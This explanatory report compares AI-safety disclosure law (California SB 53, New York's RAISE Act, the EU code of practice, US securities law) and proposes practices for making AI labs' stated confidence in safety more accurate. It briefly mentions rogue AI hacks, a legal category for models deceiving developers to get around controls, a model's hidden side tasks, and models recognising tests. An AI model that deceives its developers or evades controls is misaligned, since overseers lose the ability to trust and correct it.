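The break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger SB 53's reporting rule because, the state said, it fell below the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most kinds of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

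California is still adding rules. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor ordered safety regulations in September. On 18 November, the state announced next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). New laws also set standards for independent AI audits, according to *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (CBS News). An auditor could detect a change in confidence between internal and public documents only with access to the internal ones.

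### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write rules.

The final text of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators switched from defining large developers by computing power to defining them by revenue. The law firm Davis Polk describes the same duty to publish and follow a framework, and the same good-faith exception to a ban on misleading statements about compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance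 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what the transparency report covers for all frontier developers, large or not, including release date, languages and intended uses. None of these items is about risk. Illinois is the third state to pass a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU's model reports

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

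Under that chapter, a company sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. In the report, the company has to justify its view that the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

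EU rules give the AI Office a full report, while the public sometimes gets a summary. A company publishes the summary only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it may remove security details and commercial secrets. The AI Office can compare the two versions, so it is better able than almost any other outsider to check whether the stated confidence differs. But the code doesn't require the summary to include the uncertainties stated in the full report.

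Under the code, a company should also leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak tests and later gains in the model's abilities. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a company to act on its uncertainty. A lab with an estimate of 1.9 and a threshold of 2, for example, would find it hard to argue that it had left much margin.

Since 2 August 2026, under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information in response to a request.

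### What investors are entitled to

US securities law has the most developed rules on when a true statement is misleading, because courts have worked on the question for decades. The rules start with whether a fact is material, which the Supreme Court defined in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) as whether a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts judge uncertain events by weighing their probability against their size, so a small chance of a very large event can be material.

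A company has no general duty to reveal every material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, but can sue over half-truths. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it omits. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

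The law gives opinions more leeway than statements of fact. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, "we believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead investors if the company wrote it despite contrary advice from its lawyers. The company needn't disclose that one junior lawyer disagreed, so a lab could probably also omit a single dissent from its safety team.

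Since 1995, a safe harbour has protected companies from private lawsuits over forecasts and other forward-looking statements if they attach meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so it didn't cover Anthropic's prospectus, although courts may still take specific warnings into account. Anthropic's later forecasts can qualify now that its shares trade.

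A company that sells new shares is generally liable for a material misstatement of fact in its registration documents, even if the mistake was innocent. By contrast, investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must show intent or recklessness, and SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Testing a sentence that is literally true

The hypothetical research team's median estimate was that AI had made its research 1.9 times as fast, with a 42% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. Its company writes in a prospectus, "AI has not yet made our research twice as fast." The true figure in this example is 1.95, so the sentence is correct.

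A court would ask what a reasonable investor takes from the sentence. The company chose to mention the factor of 2, which suggests it has checked and knows the answer. An investor would be unlikely to guess that the company's staff considered the question close to 50-50. The company could argue that everybody knows such a figure is an estimate, and the words "we believe" would strengthen that argument. Even then, the sentence looks like a half-truth, because the 42% is part of the basis for the belief and conflicts with the impression of a settled answer.

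It must also be material. If passing 2 would force the company to delay a product at a cost of $5 billion, the expected cost is 0.42 × 5 = $2.1 billion. For the team with a median of 1.5 and about a one in eight chance of passing 2, it is roughly $0.6 billion. Either sum might matter to a small company but very little to a giant one. If passing 2 has no such cost, faster research is mostly good news for shareholders, and the people with a grievance would be those who sold their shares for too little.

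Adding "though a figure above 2 is plausible" would probably fix the problem, but so would deleting the whole sentence, since silence isn't a half-truth. Every rule against misleading statements has this weakness, because a company can comply by saying less. SB 53 limits this option in transparency reports, which must include risk assessment results, but not in interviews.

The same sentence would be easier to defend in a California risk report. The company could say that it honestly compared its median with the threshold, which would be a strong defense if its framework based the decision on the median. Otherwise, the attorney general could point to the 42%. No court has ruled on a sentence like this under SB 53.

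### The rules side by side

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who reads the document | Are hedges or probabilities required? | Who can compare versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, published reports | In force | Everyone | No | The attorney general, in an investigation |
| SB 53, summaries on internal use | In force | The Office of Emergency Services | No | The same office, but only against what the company publishes |
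| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Everyone | No | State investigators |
| EU code of practice | In force for companies that sign | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | A risk estimate, which may be in words | The AI Office |
| US securities law | In force | Investors | Not as such, but omitting one can make a statement misleading | The securities regulator, and investors whose lawsuits get far enough to obtain documents |

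None of these rules requires a company to disclose that it reworded a claim between its private and public texts, or to keep every draft. An official who reads only the finished private report can therefore find where it differs from the public text but may never learn how the difference arose.

Lying to Congress is a crime, but in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer isn't perjury, even if it misleads by avoiding the question. The Court made the questioner responsible for pressing for a clearer answer. The law may therefore give an executive more freedom to tell half-truths in sworn testimony to senators than it gives a company in statements to shareholders.

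Launch pages fall mainly under consumer law. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive practices law over alleged misrepresentations about ChatGPT. Courts usually don't hold companies liable for vague boasts that no reasonable customer would rely on, and "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" might count as one. A specific claim, such as a 0% rate of attacks, would be easier to test.

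### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 doesn't apply where Congress has validly overridden it, which is called pre-emption. No federal statute seems to have done this by early December 2026. In August, The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked and the Trump administration as trying to stop states from acting alone. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law, but it can't repeal one.

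SB 53 also lets California accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reporting, but its ban on misleading statements would still apply. A broad federal pre-emption law could remove both California's and New York's bans, while federal securities law would remain. Unless Congress wrote a replacement, an AI company's investors would then have a clearer right to an accurate account of its risks than the people exposed to those risks.

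## Which disclosure practices would keep stated confidence accurate?

No current law requires a lab to state its private doubts in its public documents, but labs can do so voluntarily, and evaluators and customers can ask them to. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have tried several of the practices below because they also have to describe uncertain dangers to people who can't see all the evidence.

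### A probability and a range beside every verdict

When a lab announces that a model is below a threshold, it can also publish the range of its estimate and the chance that this conclusion is wrong. The idea is an old one in intelligence analysis. Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he wanted analysts to choose words that would "convey to the reader our exact judgment." According to a CIA article, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its major product lines in January 1976.

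Two official scales are examples of a shared vocabulary. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), better known as ICD 203, is a directive that sets out a scale for US intelligence agencies.

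| Phrase | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain, or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely, or almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The IPCC's bands overlap, so a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely," while the bands in the American ICD 203 don't. Neither scale is much use for catastrophes. ICD 203 has no term for anything below 1%, and the IPCC's lowest band covers both one in a thousand and one in a million. Anthropic's "very low" didn't distinguish between those two either. A risk report would need extra bands for small probabilities, or plain numbers.

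Both systems also rate the strength of the evidence separately from the probability, and call this rating "confidence," a different meaning from the one used so far. ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. A lab that followed this rule would write, "We think this is very unlikely (below 1%). Our evidence is moderate, because the model may have recognised our tests."

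### How readers interpret the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers at an American university read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities its authors had in mind. A quarter of them took "very likely," which officially means above 90%, to mean less than 70%. For "very unlikely," officially below 10%, the median answer was 33% when the sentence contained only words and 17% when it also gave a numerical range. Adding numerical ranges reduced the share of answers outside the official bands from 53% to 41%.

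Some of the sentences were double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent," which may have confused people. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the same data in *Never Say "Not"* and found that negative wording made readers' judgements worse. But the main result held up well in a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, described in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

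A risk described only in words can sound greater than it is. If an AI lab's safety team writes "very unlikely" to mean one in a thousand, many readers will imagine a chance of about one in ten or higher.

A table of definitions at the back of the report barely helps. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ICD 203's probability phrases on 924 people and measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the official range followed the phrase in brackets. Putting the definitions in a link or a pop-up made little difference. In an earlier experiment by Budescu's group, readers opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

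Better definitions of probability words such as "likely" help somewhat. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built new scales from how Americans used these words and tested them on British and Australian readers. Between 41% and 50% of the readers' estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the IPCC's. Since at least half the estimates still fell outside the new ranges, better definitions can't replace a number.

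### Rewriting "not yet a factor of 2"

The invented research team had a central estimate of 1.9, a 90% range of about 1.3 to 2.9 and a 42% chance that the true figure was above 2. That 42% is "unlikely" on the American scale, "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's, and a "realistic possibility" in the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*. A lab could pick whichever phrase it liked and still follow an official standard.

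So the sentence "the speed-up is not yet a factor of 2" needs numbers. It could become:

> We estimate that AI makes our research on coding-heavy projects 1.9 times as fast, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.9. There is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above our threshold of 2. Our rule is to compare the central estimate with the threshold, so we treat the threshold as not met. Two of our five indicators point above 2.

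The new version rounds 42% to "about 40%" because nobody could defend the extra precision. It gives the chances on both sides of the threshold because, as Mastrandrea and colleagues point out, a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. It also states the decision rule so that readers who prefer a stricter one can apply it.

The new version is about eight times as long as the old one. When space is short, "1.9 (90% range 1.3 to 2.9, 40% chance above 2)" keeps most of the information, and an editor can't shorten it much further without visibly deleting a number.

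The lab should also explain where the 40% came from. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that interpret probability differently. A lab might similarly base one claim on a benchmark analysis and another on a show of hands.

Printing the numbers takes little time, but it makes a lab's errors of judgement easier to spot, which Ho and colleagues suggest is one reason people prefer words. A lab could protect itself by printing a range so wide that it can't be wrong, such as 1 to 10. Someone who has seen the internal range would notice, which is one reason numbers work better with outside review.

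### Records that link claims to their sources

A claim record would show how a lab arrived at the wording of each public safety claim. The lab would number the safety claims in a report and keep a private entry for each, with the internal sentence behind it, the evidence, the name of whoever approved the public wording, and the reason for dropping any hedge. Evaluators could read the entries, and the public could read a redacted version. For Anthropic's August report, the entry would have included both "not yet by a factor of 2" and the private doubt, and someone would have had to record why the report left the doubt out.

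No AI lab seems to publish a record of how its stated confidence about safety changes between internal and public documents. The IPCC comes closest with its "traceable accounts", which describe the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a conclusion and how far the experts agree. These link a conclusion to its evidence, but a lab would also need to link its internal wording to its public wording.

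If a report contained 200 important claims and each entry took 20 minutes, the record would take about 67 hours, which is manageable for a company that spends months on the tests. The bigger weakness is that staff could write the "internal" sentence last and make it match the public one. To guard against this, the lab could publish a digital fingerprint of each internal document when staff finish it. This short code reveals nothing about the text but no longer matches if anyone changes it. It wouldn't help if staff had kept their doubts out of the document from the start.

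### Redaction notes

METR's terms with the labs already let it disclose whether its findings depend significantly on redacted material. A lab could do the same for its own reports and add what conclusion the published evidence alone would support. For METR's November assessment of Anthropic, such a note might have read, "The published analysis is consistent with a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9. Our estimate of about 2 also relies on redacted evidence."

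A note about redacted passages doesn't cover evidence that was never in the report. In the pilot sabotage report, Anthropic said it was leaving out extra documentation it had given METR on how it ruled out one capability threshold, along with an internal team's report on that evidence. Anthropic disclosed these omissions, but another lab could avoid redactions by keeping awkward material in a separate file. The note should therefore cover everything the report relies on, though it would sometimes have to be vague to avoid revealing confidential details.

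### Dissent and staff surveys

US intelligence rules on expressing uncertainty grew partly out of the failure over Iraq. The October 2002 estimate used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress required regular checks on whether analysts properly express their uncertainty, and the first version of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 followed in 2007. Under the current version, agencies must tell readers about significant disagreements. An analyst who thinks a report is biased can also complain confidentially to an independent official.

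A lab could similarly publish the spread of its experts' estimates. For the invented ten-person safety team, "nine of us put the chance of a serious accident at 0.1% and one put it at 20%" would be more informative than the median or the mean, especially if the tenth person explained their estimate.

The accuracy of stated confidence depends heavily on how the lab collects estimates. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each member write down an estimate before any discussion. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 told staff what was at stake and grouped estimates of 1% and 45% under the same answer option. A better survey would let people enter any percentage anonymously, and the lab would publish their first answers next to any revised ones.

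Reporters would probably put the 20% in the headline, and in a team of ten, everyone may guess who wrote it. A lab could also influence the result by choosing whom to ask. Still, Anthropic has published critical internal reviews alongside its own reports, so a lab can evidently withstand public disagreement.

### Outside readers with both versions

A reviewer who compares the internal and public texts can catch changes that the lab's own staff missed or chose not to change back. METR did this with the August report, but only after publication. It would be better for the reviewer to see the final public draft before it is released and to publish a list of every important claim stated with more or less confidence than in its internal source. The list should include claims the reviewer agrees with, because their wording can still mislead.

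The main drawback of a review is that it takes up the time of skilled people, who are scarce. A lab could also choose a lenient reviewer, allow too few days for the review, or hand over an internal version that has already been tidied up. Common standards for auditors would make the first two harder, and OpenAI has backed California bills on auditor standards and independent safety assessments. Access to drafts and messages is the best protection against a tidied internal version, but these are what labs are least willing to share.

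### Dated corrections

Under ODNI's standards, analysts must state whether a major judgement has changed since their last report and explain what new information or reasoning changed it. ODNI also tells them to avoid stock phrases that fit any report.

An AI lab's correction log should include the old sentence, the new sentence and the reason for the change. If Anthropic's changelog had included both versions of the "achievable path" sentence, readers would have seen that the revision had reduced the goal as well as the scope.

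The log should also give the date when somebody at the lab learned of the mistake and the date when the public did. For the missing bioweapon filters, these would have been in April and August 2026. A lab could game this by being vague about the first date. A lab that corrects itself often will also look worse than one that never does, at least to people who count corrections without reading them.

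### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument for a claim about a system's safety, with each supporting claim tied to evidence. It helps here mainly because readers can see which conclusions each doubt affects.

Suppose a safety case rests on five independent claims, all of which must hold, and the lab is 95% sure of each. The chance that all five hold is 0.95^5, or about 77%. The lab could truthfully call each claim very likely, yet there would be a 23% chance that at least one is false. In that event the lab would lose its stated reason for expecting safety, though the system might still be safe.

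In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. They found this hard, but the attempt improved the argument. They also proposed a way for developers to decide which possible flaws in the argument to investigate first.

This kind of examination can be uncomfortable for a lab. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses an inability argument from Google DeepMind and reports that the test results only weakly supported the argument's stronger claims, such as that the AI lacks the stealth of top human experts. It also notes that the argument did not define "severe harm".

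Safety cases take a lot of work, and a long diagram can make a weak argument look rigorous. They can also reproduce the threshold problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a toy example in which an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. If the score's error is normally distributed, the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit is practically zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, but about one in four with a standard deviation of 0.1. The paper recommends statistical bounds elsewhere, and this example shows why a safety case needs them.

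### Scoring the forecasts

Once a lab publishes probabilities, outsiders can check them against events. The usual measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It equals (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose one lab gives a 42% chance that its speed-up is above 2, and another lab in the same position says 10%.

| Forecast | Score if the speed-up is above 2 | Score if it isn't | Average if 42% of such cases are above 2 |
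|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

If forecasts are graded with a proper scoring rule, a lab can't improve its expected score by stating anything other than what it believes. A lab that understates a risk scores better whenever nothing happens, but a lab that states the risk accurately scores better over many cases.

Brier scores, which square the gap between a forecast and the outcome, don't work well for rare catastrophes. Suppose two labs publish regular risk reports, and one puts the chance of a catastrophe in each period at 1% while the other puts it at 0.1%. After each period without a catastrophe, the first lab scores 0.0001 and the second scores 0.000001, where lower is better. The second lab stays ahead until a catastrophe happens, even if the true risk is 1%. The scores for that period would be 0.980 and 0.998, enough to cancel the second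 lab's advantage from about 180 quiet periods, but the labs' estimates need to be checked before a catastrophe happens.

Scoring forecasts about smaller events makes more sense. A lab could estimate the chance that outside testers will break a new safeguard within 30 days, or that it will find another serious gap in its monitoring this year. The scores would show whether its safety staff are generally overconfident, though skill at predicting small failures may not carry over to large ones.

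Ho and colleagues cite a study of 1,514 numerical forecasts by intelligence analysts, who claimed certainty only about 30% of the time. A lab could game its forecasting scores by choosing easy questions, since ninety near-certain answers would hide ten bad ones in the average. Someone outside the lab should therefore choose the questions. They should also decide in advance how to settle each one, because otherwise analysts may never agree on whether a speed-up was above 2.

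### Would admitting doubt destroy trust?

Some labs may worry that readers will stop believing them if they publish their doubts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this concern in five experiments with 5,780 people, four online and one on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower." On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range was small enough to be due to chance. Trust in the report's writers didn't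 fall with the range and fell slightly with the sentence.

Results were similar for migration figures, a much more divisive subject, in a sample matched to the British population. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning lowered it by about 0.55. Among 1,531 readers on the BBC site, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no measurable effect on trust. In one experiment, a range beside a central estimate didn't significantly reduce trust, but a range alone or a plus-or-minus figure did.

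These results favour the rewritten sentence, which gives an estimate and a range, over a vague "this assessment is uncertain." But the experiments used measurable facts rather than a company's forecasts about its own product, and a 1% chance of catastrophe is more upsetting than a small error in the unemployment rate. None of the formats increased trust. A lab that admits its evidence is weak should expect to lose some trust, and readers would be right to trust it less.

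### Boilerplate and silence

Another objection is that any required hedge soon becomes boilerplate. Verbal hedges are vulnerable to this, because a lab can paste "substantial uncertainty remains" into every report. Numerical estimates are less prone to it, because a lab that prints the same 40% for every model will get bad scores, and a reviewer can ask why the estimate didn't move when the evidence did. Scores hardly help with one-in-a-thousand risks, though, and a lab could copy the same tiny number for years without anyone proving it wrong.

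Automated drafting could make stated confidence inaccurate again. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, asked nine language models to choose words for given probabilities. The models usually picked the same word each time for the same input, but the words often didn't rank in the same order as the probabilities. The models were worse at describing how uncertain a forecast was. Most of them were small, so the best current models may do better. A lab can avoid the problem by having its software copy the numbers unchanged.

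The objection about internal candour is harder to answer. Staff who already worry about lawsuits may write down even fewer doubts if evaluators will compare their notes with the public report. A lab can limit the damage by linking public claims only to finished internal reports and leaving chat messages out of the record. Anonymous surveys also give worried staff a safer way to report doubts. But no disclosure practice can stop courts from demanding nearly anything a company has written.

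If labs keep their internal documents secret, the doubts recorded in them don't help the public. The best compromise between secrecy and full disclosure is probably to make a few formal records very candid and exempt informal conversation from disclosure.

### Which practice addresses which cause?

The practices are ranked by how many of the seven AI cases compared earlier each would probably have improved, with the cheaper practice first in a tie.

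| Rank | Practice | Main cause it addresses | Cases it would probably have improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability and range | Thresholds, summarising | Four: the factor of 2, "0 of 16," "all evidence suggests," the threshold in the prospectus |
| 2 | Outside reader with both versions, before publication | Press and legal editing, competition | Four: the factor of 2, "0 of 16," Opus 4.6's hidden side tasks, Astra's launch page |
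| 3 | Claim records | Press and legal editing, summarising | Three: the factor of 2, "0 of 16," Astra's launch page |
| 4 | Dated corrections | Delay | Two: the bioweapon filters, Opus 4.6's hidden side tasks |
| 5 | Published dissent and surveys | Disagreement among staff | One: "0 of 16" |
| 6 | Safety cases | Ignorance | One: the bioweapon filters |
| 7 | Redaction notes | Secrecy | None |
| 8 | Scored forecasts | Overconfidence shared by private and public texts | None yet, since scores take time |

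Safety cases get credit for the filters because a claim such as "our filters cover all traffic" needs evidence, and someone looking for it might have found the contractors' platforms. Redaction notes may deserve to rank higher than seventh, because outsiders can count only the cases they know about, and successful secrecy would have hidden the others.
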